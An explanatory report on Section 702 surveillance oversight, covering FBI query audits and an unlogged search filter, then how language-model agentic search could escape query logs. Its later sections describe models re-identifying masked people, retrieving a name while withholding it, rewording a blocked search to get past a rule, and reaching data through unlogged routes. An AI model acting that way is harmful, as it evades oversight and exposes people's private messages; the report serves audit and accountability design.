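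ODNI also said in that announcement that its review ensures redactions don't conceal violations of law or spare an agency embarrassment. Critics think the delay does just that. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misuse of Section 702. In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff wrote to Clayton and Attorney General Todd Blanche, demanding by November 6 an explanation and the names of the officials responsible.

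The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, asked ODNI for the opinion in October under the Freedom of Information Act. It received no response and sued in federal court in Washington on November 24, when the release was 72 days overdue. EPIC argues that the public needs the ruling now because it is the only legal document allowing the program to continue while Congress decides whether to restore the statute. Even if EPIC wins, it might not get the full text, because the Act lets agencies withhold properly classified information. On November 28, Rijo (2026) still described the ruling as secret in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*.

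### Evasion, or a sorting feature reclassified

The Brennan Center sees a pattern of evasion. It says the FBI used a tool to search Section 702 data "under the radar," broke requirements that Congress had just written into law, and continued with a similar tool after the first one became known. It concludes that the FBI and the Justice Department can't police themselves, and that agents should need a warrant or a FISA order before they read Americans' messages.

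The Board's staff give a much milder account, in which a feature older than the rules turned out to count as a query and the FBI fixed it. They judge the risk to privacy to have been "minimal" and welcome the court's being told about the problem. *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, supports this account. Narrowing the data "was not originally seen as a separate query," but the Justice Department later decided that it should be.

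Engineers built the filter in 2014, so they can't have designed it to get around a law from 2018 or 2024. An analyst could have used it later to avoid the paperwork, but no public document shows that anyone did. If the filter ran queries using U.S.-person terms, the missing records were violations even if everyone involved acted in good faith, because the duty to record those terms doesn't depend on intent.

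The staff argue that the risk was minimal because, with rare exceptions, the filter showed analysts only messages that their original query had already returned. (At one point they call the two sets of results "entirely co-extensive," but elsewhere, more plausibly, they describe the second as a subset of the first.) This is a good answer to the fear that the filter exposed large amounts of new material, but it is less convincing about the engineer. An analyst with 400 results might never have read the 14 messages from Ohio, and the filter put them together on one screen. If the analyst had chosen a whole case file instead of one address, the filter could have gathered an American's exchanges with several targets. The special rules for U.S.-person queries exist largely because of that kind of attention to one person.

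The Brennan Center is right that the published query counts are incomplete. It makes this point about 2024, but the filter was also running in every earlier year. If analysts always used it at about the same rate, the FBI's searches still fell steeply, though the true totals were higher than reported both before and after the decline. If analysts turned to the filter as the paperwork for ordinary searches grew, the real decline was smaller than the reported one. Nobody can find out which happened. The repaired filter may account for some of the increase in reported queries in 2025, because each use of it that names an American now counts.

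The milder account is less plausible for the tools in the 2026 ruling. The Board's staff and the Volokh Conspiracy were discussing the older filter, and both published on April 2, a week before the first newspaper report of the ruling. By then the FBI and the Justice Department had known for more than a year that a filter could run queries, so they could hardly have overlooked the question again. They may have believed that a differently built tool only sorted results, and the court may have disagreed. That would be a legal mistake rather than an evasion, but the agencies would still lack a complete record of whose messages their analysts had singled out.

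## What query records and audits can detect

When an FBI system identifies a search as a U.S.-person query, it stores a detailed record, which two offices check. These offices have found few violations since 2024. But their reviewers start from the log, so they catch mislabeled searches mainly by sampling, and they can't use the log to find a search that the software never recorded.

### From the search box to the court

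Suppose an FBI analyst wants to search Section 702 data for the email address of the engineer in Ohio. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, whose October 2025 review covers the first year under RISAA, describes the procedure:

1. The analyst fills in an approval form and sends it to an FBI attorney. RISAA would also let a supervisor approve the search, but the FBI has kept that job for attorneys. An approval lasts at most 180 days.
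2. In the search system, the analyst chooses to include FISA data and marks the address as a U.S.-person term, a presumed U.S.-person term or neither.
3. The analyst selects any sensitive category that applies, such as the news media, types the factual reason for the search, and enters the attorney's name and the date of approval. Only then does the search run.
4. Every week, the Justice Department's National Security Division and the FBI's own Office of Internal Auditing get logs of these searches.
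5. The FBI's auditors compare the search with the approval form. They check that the terms match and that the analyst applied any limits the attorney had approved, such as a date range. If something is missing, they email the analyst.
6. The Division makes its own decision on whether the search broke the rules. If it did, the Division must notify the FISA Court, and the department includes the violation in its twice-yearly reports to Congress.

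The Division also reviews every identified U.S.-person query at the CIA and the NCTC, and every U.S.-person term that the NSA approves for searching.

Much of the evidence in this process comes from the analyst, who supplies both the label and the reason. If the analyst marks the engineer's address as foreign, the system doesn't ask for a reason, and the search is left out of the full review, so reviewers see it only if they pick it for a sample. They may then have to ask the analyst to explain a search from weeks or months earlier, which the analyst may not remember. One mid-sized field office avoids this problem by requiring a written reason and an attorney's approval for every Section 702 search, including those about foreigners. Its staff told the inspector general that the extra work was manageable.

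The FBI's internal auditors have had trouble keeping up. During the inspector general's review, the unit that audits national security work had three FBI employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. It didn't receive logs from the FBI's second, less-used search system until March 2025.

### How the FBI came to keep these records

In 2018 Congress required each agency to keep a record of every U.S.-person term it used in a query. The FBI proposed to record all its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans. The FISA Court ruled in October 2018 that this did not satisfy the statute, and an appeals panel agreed in 2019. In its 2018 opinion, the FISA Court also found that the FBI had run so many unjustified searches that its procedures, in practice, violated the Fourth Amendment, and it criticized the FBI for not making analysts write down their reasons for searching.

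According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion, the appeals panel also allowed the court to judge proposed procedures partly by how agencies carry out the current ones. Audit results can therefore affect whether the court approves the program for another year.

After the 2018 ruling, the FBI began requiring analysts to give a reason for their searches, but it let them pick one from a drop-down list. In 2021 the court doubted that a reason picked from a list counted as a written statement of facts, and the FBI switched to free text. Analysts could still run a search first and give the reason only before opening the results, and some found ways to read the results without giving one. In September 2023 the FBI made them enter the reason before searching.

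A newer tool could weaken this evidence again. The FBI's auditors have developed a training program called Query Assistant, which rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk and points out likely labeling mistakes, such as a U.S. phone number marked as foreign. The developers were also exploring machine learning to help analysts write their reasons. This might make the explanations clearer, but reviewers would learn less from them about what the analyst knew, a problem similar to that of the drop-down list.

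Many of the FBI's worst violations came from batch jobs, because one bad decision could apply to thousands of people. In one case, an employee ran the names of more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Another batch covered people arrested during the protests and unrest of summer 2020. The Division traced tens of thousands of improper queries to batches run from 2019 through 2021.

In June 2021, the FBI began requiring an attorney's approval for batches of 100 or more queries, and in September 2023 it extended the requirement to all batches. The Division reviewed every batch after that and, by the time of the inspector general's report, had found only two queries that failed the standard. But the FBI approved only 29 batches from September 2023 through May 2025, compared with 51 in the spring of 2022 alone.

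The public learned the scale of the earlier violations in 2023 from a declassified court opinion and a report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. In *Review and Reform*, testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center cites a March 2022 notice in which the government told the court of more than 278,000 improper FBI queries. That figure covers all raw FISA information, not only Section 702. Goitein also lists 141 searches for people who had protested the police killing of George Floyd, and other searches for crime victims who had come to the FBI for help and people who had come there to do repairs.

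Labels were also unreliable. The Division found more than 60,000 labeling violations in 2021, and over 90 percent of the mislabeled queries were about Americans but had been marked as foreign by analysts. Reviewers could find these errors because the FBI's systems had stored the search terms.

### What the reviews found

The recent error rates come from reviews with different designs:

| Searches reviewed | Number | Failed the query standard |
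|---|---|---|
| Audited searches in 17 FBI field divisions, August 2023 to October 2024 | 19,364 | 171 (0.9%) |
| Searches marked as U.S.-person queries, in notices the court received by March 14, 2025 | 4,732 | 31 (0.66%) |
| Searches marked as U.S.-person queries, April 2024 to April 2025 | 9,089 | 68 (0.75%) |
| Random FBI-wide sample of searches marked as foreign, May to June 2024 | 498 | 2 (0.4%), plus 2 mislabeled U.S.-person queries |

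The first two rows come from the court's March 2025 opinion and the last two from the inspector general. The second and third rows overlap heavily, so they don't independently confirm each other.

The figure for the 17 divisions is a poor test of RISAA, because about 13,400 of the searches came from review periods that ended by April 2024, the month the law took effect. The share of searches that failed the standard was 0.7 percent in those periods and 1.3 percent in later ones. The increase doesn't show that the FBI got worse, because a single division produced 46 of the 79 later failures from only 396 searches. Without that division, the later rate would be 0.6 percent. Some of the later figures also leave out U.S.-person queries, which the Division had started reviewing separately.

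Earlier opinions show how much the rate can vary depending on which offices and dates are reviewed. It was 1.8 percent in the reviews the court summarized in April 2023, 4.2 percent a year later, and 1.1 percent in September 2024. The inspector general's longer comparison shows the improvement more clearly. About 9.4 percent of reviewed queries failed in 2021, 3.1 percent in 2022, and less than 1 percent in the year after RISAA.

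The mistakes also became less serious. Of the 68 U.S.-person queries that failed that year, 37 contained typing errors. A typo counts as a failure because an analyst who mistypes the engineer's address has no factual basis for expecting the address actually searched to return foreign intelligence. Another 13 queries failed mostly because analysts forgot to apply limits that an attorney had approved. The remaining 18, about 0.2 percent of the total, lacked enough facts to justify them. Other searches met the standard but broke a procedural rule, usually because the analyst hadn't obtained an attorney's approval. These brought the total number of violations to 127.

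Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 matters involving improper queries and found negligence in six. In one of the six, an employee had deliberately marked a U.S.-person query as foreign so they could read the results without writing a reason. The query met the standard, and the system has since changed. But an analyst with a bad reason for searching would have an even stronger motive to mislabel the query.

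The court has been less satisfied with how the FBI labels its searches than with the searches themselves. A quarterly report from December 2024 listed 2,275 U.S.-person queries, 56 queries wrongly marked as foreign and 261 wrongly marked as American. Of the 261, the FBI had mislabeled 113 on purpose while updating and testing its systems. The court concluded that, even without those, the FBI needed to keep more accurate records.

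In the inspector general's figures, 66 of roughly 11,200 searches marked as foreign were mislabeled U.S.-person queries, or 0.6 percent. This is a better estimate of the error rate than the 2.5 percent obtained by dividing the 56 by 2,275, because reviewers find such mistakes among searches marked as foreign and check only some of those. One person who relied on outdated guidance made 37 of the 66 mistakes. If the FBI ran 100,000 searches marked as foreign in a year, the 0.6 percent rate would put about 600 U.S.-person queries outside the full review, a sizable omission compared with the 5,518 in the official count for 2024.

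The inspector general acknowledged that the review covered only one year, too short to show that the improvement would last. The office also relied on the Division's decisions rather than judging any queries itself. Because the FBI made so many changes within a few years, the office didn't try to measure the effect of each one.

When the FBI's Deputy Director denies a request for a sensitive search, the FBI keeps no record of the request. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, recalled denying several, and another witness remembered "two or three". Without records of these requests, an outsider can't tell how strict the approval process is. The inspector general recommended keeping them, but the FBI replied that this would take additional resources without further protecting Americans' privacy.

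Having two sets of reviewers could, in principle, help estimate how many violations both missed. Suppose the Division found 60 violations, the FBI's auditors found 50, and 40 appeared on both lists. The auditors then caught two-thirds of the Division's 60. If they caught two-thirds of all violations, there were 75 in total. The two lists together contain 70, so about five remain undiscovered. This calculation works only if the reviewers are independent, but the two offices exchange information that can influence their findings, and they apply somewhat different rules. The inspector general decided that comparing their results wasn't practical.

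The inspector general recommended that the Division keep reviewing every U.S.-person query after RISAA's temporary requirement ended. The FBI said in September 2025 that it would keep working with the Division to review them all.

### What a sample can miss

If 0.5 percent of searches are improper, each search that reviewers draw at random has a 99.5 percent chance of being proper. The chance that all 500 searches in a sample are proper is 0.995^500, or about 8 percent. In those cases reviewers would find nothing wrong, even though 500 of every 100,000 searches were improper.

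A larger sample helps, unless the improper searches aren't in the log. The table gives the chance that a random sample from the log contains none of them:

| Improper searches | Sample of 500 | Sample of 1,000 | Sample of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200, all logged | 8% | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000, all logged | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Any number, none logged | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Division's random sample of 498 searches found four violations, or 0.8 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 2 percent.

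The calculation also holds only if reviewers recognize every improper search they see. If they recognize only 60 percent, a rate of 0.5 percent would appear to be 0.3 percent, and the chance of finding no improper searches in a sample of 500 would rise from 8 to 22 percent. This is a particular concern for searches marked as foreign, which usually have no written reason.

Improper searches also tend to cluster. In the reviews of 18 field offices and one headquarters division, 43 of the 149 violations among searches marked as foreign came from one person, who was using queries to find and delete spam. A random sample from the whole FBI gives every such search a chance of selection, but a review of one office covers only that office. The Division told the inspector general that it planned to review the four largest offices every other year and the rest every three or four years, so a local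 problem could last for years unless an FBI-wide sample happened to include it.

None of these methods would have found the uses of the participants filter, which the FBI's system didn't log. They would also miss searches by a language model that reached the database through an unlogged connection. If the model ran 2,000 searches for Americans this way, the Division could review every entry in the log and correctly report that more than 99 percent met the standard, without having seen any of the 2,000.

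### Whether the reforms are working

In *Review and Reform*, testimony for the same Senate hearing as Goitein's, Klein (2026) said of RISAA's changes, "Those reforms are working." Klein, who directs a center for security and law at the University of Texas, relied on the inspector general's findings. Klein also noted that the FBI's U.S.-person queries fell "from nearly 4 million in 2021" to 5,518 in 2024, but said the decline began before RISAA, under greater scrutiny and limits set by the Attorney General and the FISA Court.

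That comparison exaggerates the fall. The official figure for 2021 was at most 3.4 million and included repeated searches, whereas the 2024 figure counts each term once. With each term counted once, the 2021 total was 2,964,643, and batch jobs for one cyber investigation accounted for most of the increase from 2020. The 2022 figure, 119,383, is a fairer starting point, and the fall from there to 5,518 in 2024 is still about 95 percent.

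Goitein argues that counting each term only once leaves out repeat searches that matter, because an agent who searches for the same person again may find new messages. The 2022 total including repeats was 204,090. While the FBI's count fell, U.S.-person queries by the NSA, CIA and NCTC rose from 4,684 in 2022 to 7,845 in 2024, when those three agencies together reported more than the FBI did.

Goitein's main objection is that the FBI's 2024 search total is unknown because nobody counted searches made with the participants filter. The reported number fell by more than 90 percent in one year. Goitein considers it "highly implausible" that RISAA's new requirements caused the entire drop, since most of the law's reforms were already FBI policy, and suggests that the uncounted searches could help explain it.

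The earlier reforms may also explain much of the fall. In September 2023, the FBI started requiring a reason before each U.S.-person query and an attorney's approval for every batch. It also removed FISA data from a system that searched many datasets at once. The FBI's counting year ends in November, so these changes affected only the last few months of the 2023 count but all of the 2024 count. Approved batch jobs fell from 62 in the first count to 13 in the second. In April 2024, RISAA added its approval rule for every U.S.-person query. Together, these changes could have caused a very large drop, but nobody has measured their effects.

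The rise to 7,413 in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. Some of it may come from the repaired filter. The number of queries in batches also rose, by 2,813, which is more than the entire increase of 1,895 in U.S.-person terms. But the batches may have included many foreign terms, so it is unclear how much of the increase they explain.

Klein also says that no intentional abuse of Section 702 has ever been documented. The employee who deliberately mislabeled a query may not be an exception, because the query met the standard and the FBI treated the case as negligence. More importantly, a violation usually can't be documented unless there is a record of it. The audits therefore support Klein's view only for searches that the FBI logged.

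The FBI could resolve part of this disagreement by publishing how many of its 2025 queries came from the repaired filter. If the filter accounted for 4,000 of them, the 2024 count probably missed thousands of searches. We could infer less from a figure of 50, because analysts may use the filter less often now that it requires approval and a written reason.

To find out whether other tools still allow unlogged searches, reviewers could run known searches through every function of each system and check which ones appear in the log. For past searches, they would need records from another source, possibly the security monitoring of employees' computers. The FBI told the court that its monitoring data probably includes some raw FISA information. But the court's opinion redacts most of its discussion of the monitoring, so it is unclear whether the data could show who used a filter or whose messages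 they selected.

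## What a log must hold when the search is by meaning

A log that records every search can still leave out what a reviewer needs, because today's query rules and records are built around an identifier that somebody types. In the July 2026 Just Security article on foreign surveillance, Faiza Patel describes three ways language models defeat this design. A model can bring up an American whose identifier nobody entered, write and refine its own search terms, or identify the person behind a masked name in a report.

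Models can do all three. Whether they could do so without leaving a record depends largely on how an agency sets up the tool.

### Searches that name nobody

Semantic search finds people by description no matter how an agency configures it, so Patel's first claim follows from the technology. A companion article, Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, points out that an analyst can start with a characteristic and ask for everyone who shares it. For example, the analyst could ask who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. The analyst can't label this as a search for a particular American, because nobody knows yet whom it will find.

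The rules are somewhat broader than Patel suggests. NSA's public explainer, *U.S. Person Query Terms Explained*, describes a U.S.-person term as something "like an email address or phone number". The binding text, NSA's *Querying Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024), also covers pieces of information that identify someone only in combination, and its definition is "not limited to any single category of information or technology". For example, "Ford Crown Victoria" is not normally a U.S.-person term but can be when combined with a license plate number. By that logic, "the rocket engineer in Dayton who sells to foreign buyers" may well be a U.S.-person term even though it contains no name.

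The gap is widest for open-ended questions. When a search describes someone, the rules work if somebody notices that the description fits only one or a few people. The NSA's procedures say this may take a case-by-case assessment by "a trained intelligence professional". That person would have trouble keeping up with a model that writes several searches in a few seconds.

Patel's second claim, that a model can write its own search terms, is true of any agentic search, but those terms can still be logged. If the model can reach the database only through the analysts' search system, that system can record the model's terms as it would an analyst's, and could also check whether they are approved. NSA lawyers must approve a U.S.-person term before anyone uses it to search message content, and each approval lasts up to a year. Software could compare every term the model writes with the list of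 approved terms and block an unapproved search for the Ohio engineer's address.

This protection fails if the model can reach the data another way. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) tests agents that search a collection of documents with terminal commands and no index. A log attached to a search engine would not record those searches.

*Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* (Restore the Fourth, 2026) predicts that agents will type prompts that they won't have to log or justify. The prediction is based on news reports about contract talks, not on a description of a working tool. It also conflicts with existing law, which requires a record of "each United States person query term used for a query", as FindLaw quotes the statute. That duty applies to a model's search terms too, so an unlogged search for an American's address would break the law.

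### Inferring a masked identity

Patel's third claim rests on research into re-identification, which means working out who an anonymous text is about. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarized each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to a model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 people, or 67 percent, and about 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The model also identified 9 of 33 scientists from real interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

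Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people, so that they knew every correct answer. Three models identified 15 to 28 percent of the subjects from their training alone, without searching the web, so a model could also identify people on a classified network with no internet connection. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify. At least one model still identified the subject in 85.3 percent of them.

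These figures probably overstate the risk to the engineer in Ohio. The people in both tests had put a lot about themselves online, and the 85.3 percent figure counts an interview as a success if any of several models solved it, using interviews already known to be solvable. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes a study that found the risk low for well-anonymized Swiss court rulings. These rulings may be a closer match for intelligence reports because professionals edited them to hide identities. However, the study is at least a year old, and models have improved.

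Unlike the models in these tests, an agency's model may be able to search the raw messages behind a report. It could then find out who "a U.S. person" is by searching for details from the report and finding the engineer's email. A good query log would record that search, but it wouldn't show whether a model had identified the engineer from its training.

Patel says such an inference leaves "no obvious paper trail". This is true if the agency records only search terms and formal requests to unmask a name. If it also stores prompts and answers, a reviewer can at least see when the model has named someone. It is harder to detect when the model has inferred who the person is but left that out of its answer.

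Wen and Li measured how often this happens. When they instructed models to protect privacy, correct identifications fell from 75.1 to 21.6 percent. But the model had already retrieved the name in 37 percent of the answers that withheld it, and 58 percent still described details that set the person apart. Some models never named anyone correctly, yet retrieved the subject in up to 62 percent of interviews. A reviewer who read only those models' answers would have concluded that the instruction worked perfectly.

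*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that safeguards against linking clues to a person can also make a model worse at legitimate work. This would be a serious drawback for intelligence agencies, since linking clues to people is much of what analysts do.

### One question and eight searches

Suppose an analyst asks a model who supplies the purchasing agent. The model runs eight searches that return 50 passages each, so it reads up to 400 different passages. It shows the analyst five. Eight searches is a modest number. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), commercial models answering difficult questions from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents averaged roughly 9 to 26 searches per question, though each search returned only five results.

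In this invented case, the third search finds the engineer's address, and the fourth is a search for that address. The sixth is for "a relative in Ohio who handles the export paperwork", which fits only the engineer's cousin. Of the 400 passages, the engineer wrote 48 and the cousin wrote 12. The analyst sees five passages, all written by foreigners.

| What the log holds | Entries | What a reviewer can find | What a reviewer can't find |
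|---|---|---|---|
| Typed terms | 1 | A question about a foreigner's suppliers | Any sign of the engineer or the cousin |
| Generated queries | 8 | The engineer's address in the fourth search; a suspiciously specific description in the sixth | Whose messages came back |
| Retrieved passages | Up to 400 | The 60 passages by Americans, including the cousin's 12 | Why the model looked for them, and which ones affected the answer |

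A reviewer who saw only the typed question would probably approve the search. Software could find the address in the generated queries, but somebody would have to read the sixth query to realize that it describes one person. The list of passages is the only log that shows how much of the two Americans' correspondence the model read. The five displayed passages are just over 1 percent of what it read.

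A list of retrieved passages is also a fairly good guide to what a model could have learned about someone's identity. In Wen and Li's tests, when the subject had appeared in a search result, models identified them in over 88 percent of cases.

The NSA's definition of a query excludes a user's later sorting of the results, for example by date. A model that reduces 400 passages to five goes well beyond such sorting because it chooses passages for what they say, though an agency might argue that the exclusion still applies.

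### The contents of a fuller record

For each U.S.-person term, the NSA must record the term, the date, the user and a statement of facts that justifies the search. For searches of message content, it must also record which lawyer approved the term and how long the approval lasts. If a system can't make an electronic record, staff must write one, but this would be impractical for a model that runs hundreds of searches a day.

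A record for agentic search would need more fields:

| Field | What it would show in the example |
|---|---|
| Prompt and stated purpose | The analyst asked about a foreigner and gave a reason |
| User, permissions and approvals | Who started the search, whose access the model used, and whether anyone approved the engineer's address |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and the index | Which software made the choices |
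| Each generated query, including blocked ones | The fourth search used an address from the third |
| Items retrieved and items read | The model had the cousin's 12 passages in its input |
| Items shown | The analyst saw five passages, none by an American |
| Later actions | Whether the answer led to a report, a watchlist entry or another search |

Retrieved and read need separate entries because software may cut the results short before the model gets them.

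Leaving out a single field can make a rule impossible to check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that if a rule depends on a fact that none of the relevant entries contains, a reviewer can't tell whether the system complied, however many entries there are. The FBI's 2018 plan to log every search without marking the ones about Americans had this defect.

Nian and colleagues also want records to include failed attempts and retries. Suppose the software blocks a search for the engineer's address, and the model then searches for "rocket engineer in Dayton". The second search looks like an ordinary description unless the log also shows the blocked attempt, which suggests that the second search was a way around the rule.

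Whether the log should include the model's reasoning is contested. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) designed a record with eight fields, including the action the model proposed, the automatic checks on it, any human approval, what the software actually ran and which sources the model used. They left out the model's written reasoning because it differs between models and versions, it may contain private information, and the model's supplier may forbid customers to log it.

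If the log left out the model's reasoning, a reviewer could see that the model read the engineer's messages and then searched for the cousin, but not what it concluded in between. Written reasoning might fill that gap, but it isn't dependable evidence. According to Just Security, AI companies concede that there is no reliable way to look inside a working model and check that it is reasoning correctly.

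A complete record can also be too much to follow. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, observe that reviewers given a detailed list of an agent's actions must still work out which ones mattered. Their system links each claim in the agent's output to the actions, files and checks that support it. For the analyst's question, it could connect the sentence naming a supplier to three or four of the 400 passages. The researchers demonstrated it on coding and data analysis, not on searches of private messages. Such links would help someone check the answer, but they would leave out the cousin's messages if the model read them and dropped the lead.

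### Protecting the record from changes

Reviewers also need to know that nobody has altered the log. The usual method uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from data and that changes if the data changes. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone deletes the fourth search, the hash stored with the fifth will not match the entry now before it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten places. The chain revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry could expose them. When the software also calculated a combined hash for every batch of 100 entries, it caught every edit and deletion. Whoever controls the whole system could still write a second, internally consistent log, and detecting this requires a copy of the batch hashes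 stored elsewhere. The researchers put theirs on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events. They note that parties who have already agreed on an auditor may do better with something simpler. An agency and its overseers are in that position.

This takes very little computing. The full system took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes of storage per event, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Checking each action before it happens takes longer. Nian and colleagues describe a gate called Aegis that can allow an action, block it or hold it for a person to review, and that signs a record of each decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. It stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless actions. At that rate, a question that needs eight searches has about a 9 percent chance of at least one false alarm, which could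 lead busy analysts to ask for a looser gate.

Neither system can prove that its log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder protects only the events that reach it. Chaining the FBI's old query log would not have added the missing uses of the participants filter. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest secure hardware that could prove that an approved, unmodified program handles every action, but they haven't built it.

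A missing log can be only partly reconstructed afterwards. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each model writes. In tests with four to six cooperating agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of the text to the right agent. This can help establish which model wrote a sentence in a report, but not whose messages the model had read.

### Access checks at the moment of retrieval

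An access check can prevent improper access, which a log only shows afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the databases companies use to store embeddings arrived without the access controls that older databases had developed over forty years. Early versions of several didn't require users to log in. Classified systems may be much better protected, but the paper also warns that software can turn an embedding back into most of the original text, and this applies to any system. If an agency deletes the engineer's email but keeps its embedding, much of the email can therefore still be recovered.

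*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) compares the main ways to restrict a search to what the user is allowed to see. The software can search everything and then discard the passages the user isn't allowed to see, which saves storage but loses good results. If an analyst may see a tenth of the database, a search that returns 50 passages will leave about five on average, and the software would have to fetch around 500 to end up with 50. The agency can instead build a separate index for each group of users, but it then has to store a message once for every group that shares it. Other designs partition the data to balance lost results against extra storage.

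*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that protections of this kind commonly reduce speed, usefulness or search quality. It describes a design that checks the user's permission at every step through a network of linked records. That would suit agentic search, since permission to read one record doesn't imply permission to read the records it links to.

A legal problem arises if the model has access to data that the analyst does not. Under the NSA's definition, a search is not a query if the user "does not receive" raw Section 702 information because the user has no access to it. If the model reads 400 passages that the analyst cannot access and answers in its own words, an agency could claim that the analyst received no raw information and so made no query. The exception was presumably meant for systems that keep the data out of the search. Limiting the model to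 the permissions of the person who asked would avoid the problem.

### Why a repeated search may give different results

If a log holds the query but not the results, a reviewer might try running the search again. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang and Tallent, 2025) reports that five runs of each search returned the same documents in the same order when the data, software and settings stayed the same.

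An intelligence database changes all the time. When Wang and Tallent added 1,980 documents to a collection of 7,920, about 80 percent of each search's original top 50 stayed in the top 50. The new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection and took about a fifth of the places, so how much the results change probably depends mostly on how much an agency has added. The remaining documents kept their order, which suggests that the new ones mainly pushed out results near the bottom of the list.

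Replacing the embedding model had a bigger effect. Any two of the three models compared shared only 43 to 54 percent of their top 50 results. If an agency upgraded its model between the search and the audit, a reviewer who reran the search might see only about half of the original results.

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that repeated runs can differ even with a fixed configuration if components that rely on random numbers behave differently. Just Security notes that the language model may also give materially different answers to the same question.

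In agentic search, the model uses earlier results to choose its next search, so a small early difference can change everything that follows. If a reviewer repeats the searches and the third no longer returns a message containing an engineer's address, the model may never run the fourth, and the repeat will look harmless. The log therefore has to list what each original search returned. Recording the software versions helps a reviewer understand a mismatch, but an agency can repeat the searches properly only if it has also kept the old model and a copy of the old index.

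### Volume, sensitive logs and vague queries

Suppose 1,000 analysts each ask a model 20 questions a day, 250 days a year. If each question leads to eight searches and each search returns up to 50 passages, that makes 5 million questions, 40 million searches and up to 2 billion retrieved passages a year. At 512 bytes per log entry, recording the searches would take about 20 gigabytes and listing the retrieved passages up to about one terabyte, which would all fit on an ordinary hard drive.

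Reading the log takes the most work. At one minute per search, reviewing 40 million searches would occupy more than 300 people full-time for a year, so reviewers would need software to choose which entries to read. Well-organized fields make those entries easier to find. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one relevant safety check, a text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, while a search of a structured log returned only the right one. They had planted the incident and written the searches themselves, so a real investigation would probably go less smoothly.

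A log that copies every passage becomes another database of private messages, with a note of which ones interested an analyst. Storing only a reference number and a hash for each passage avoids this, but once the agency deletes the original, a reviewer can't tell whether the model had a good reason to read it. The NSA must keep its records of U.S.-person query terms for at least five years. If someone searches for a U.S. person a year before that person's emails are due for deletion, the record will outlast the emails by at least four years.

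Encryption can limit what reviewers see. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each entry has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys. The agency keeps the other 997, so the auditor needs enough unencrypted information to decide which three to request. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a different protection for sensitive logs, differential privacy, as future work. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. It would be useful for publishing totals but not for investigating a particular search.

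Searches of the log might even be exempt from the query rules that the log exists to enforce. The NSA's definition of a query excludes searches in the systems that monitor its employees' computer use, as long as the only raw information searched is what the monitoring captured. If the agency kept its model logs in those systems, someone could search the passages in the logs without the search counting as a query. Other rules limit how staff may use monitoring data, but the exclusion is still a good reason to keep message text out of the log.

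The remaining difficulty is deciding which searches concern Americans. When a person's status is unknown, the NSA presumes that someone known to be in the United States is a U.S. person and that someone abroad, or in an unknown place, is not. "The engineer in Ohio" and "the supplier who writes in English" could describe the same person, but only the first description places that person in the United States and so leads to the presumption that they are American.

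Software could look at the results instead. If 46 of the 50 passages from one search come from a single American, the search has singled that person out, whatever words the model used. But by then the software has retrieved the messages, and the rules for searching content require approval beforehand. The test also works only if the agency knows which senders are American. To find out, it might have to research people nobody was interested in. It could mark them as "unknown" instead, but then the log couldn't show how many of the 400 passages came from Americans.

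## What a human reviewer adds

Even with a complete log, somebody has to decide whether a model's search for the engineer in Ohio was justified. People who want to keep "a human in the loop" may have any of three jobs in mind:

1. Giving a reason before the search runs.
2. Checking the result against the messages it came from.
3. Answering for the outcome if the search was improper or the result was wrong.

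The query standard requires only the first job. It covers the purpose and facts that "the person conducting the query" had beforehand, but doesn't require anyone to compare a model's summary with the emails it summarizes. Other rules cover part of the second job. For example, NSA analysts must review Section 702 information before it leaves the agency, but that rule doesn't apply to what they read themselves. For the third job, the record of a U.S.-person query identifies a user, whom the agency can discipline, but the standard doesn't specify who is responsible when that user relied on software that was wrong.

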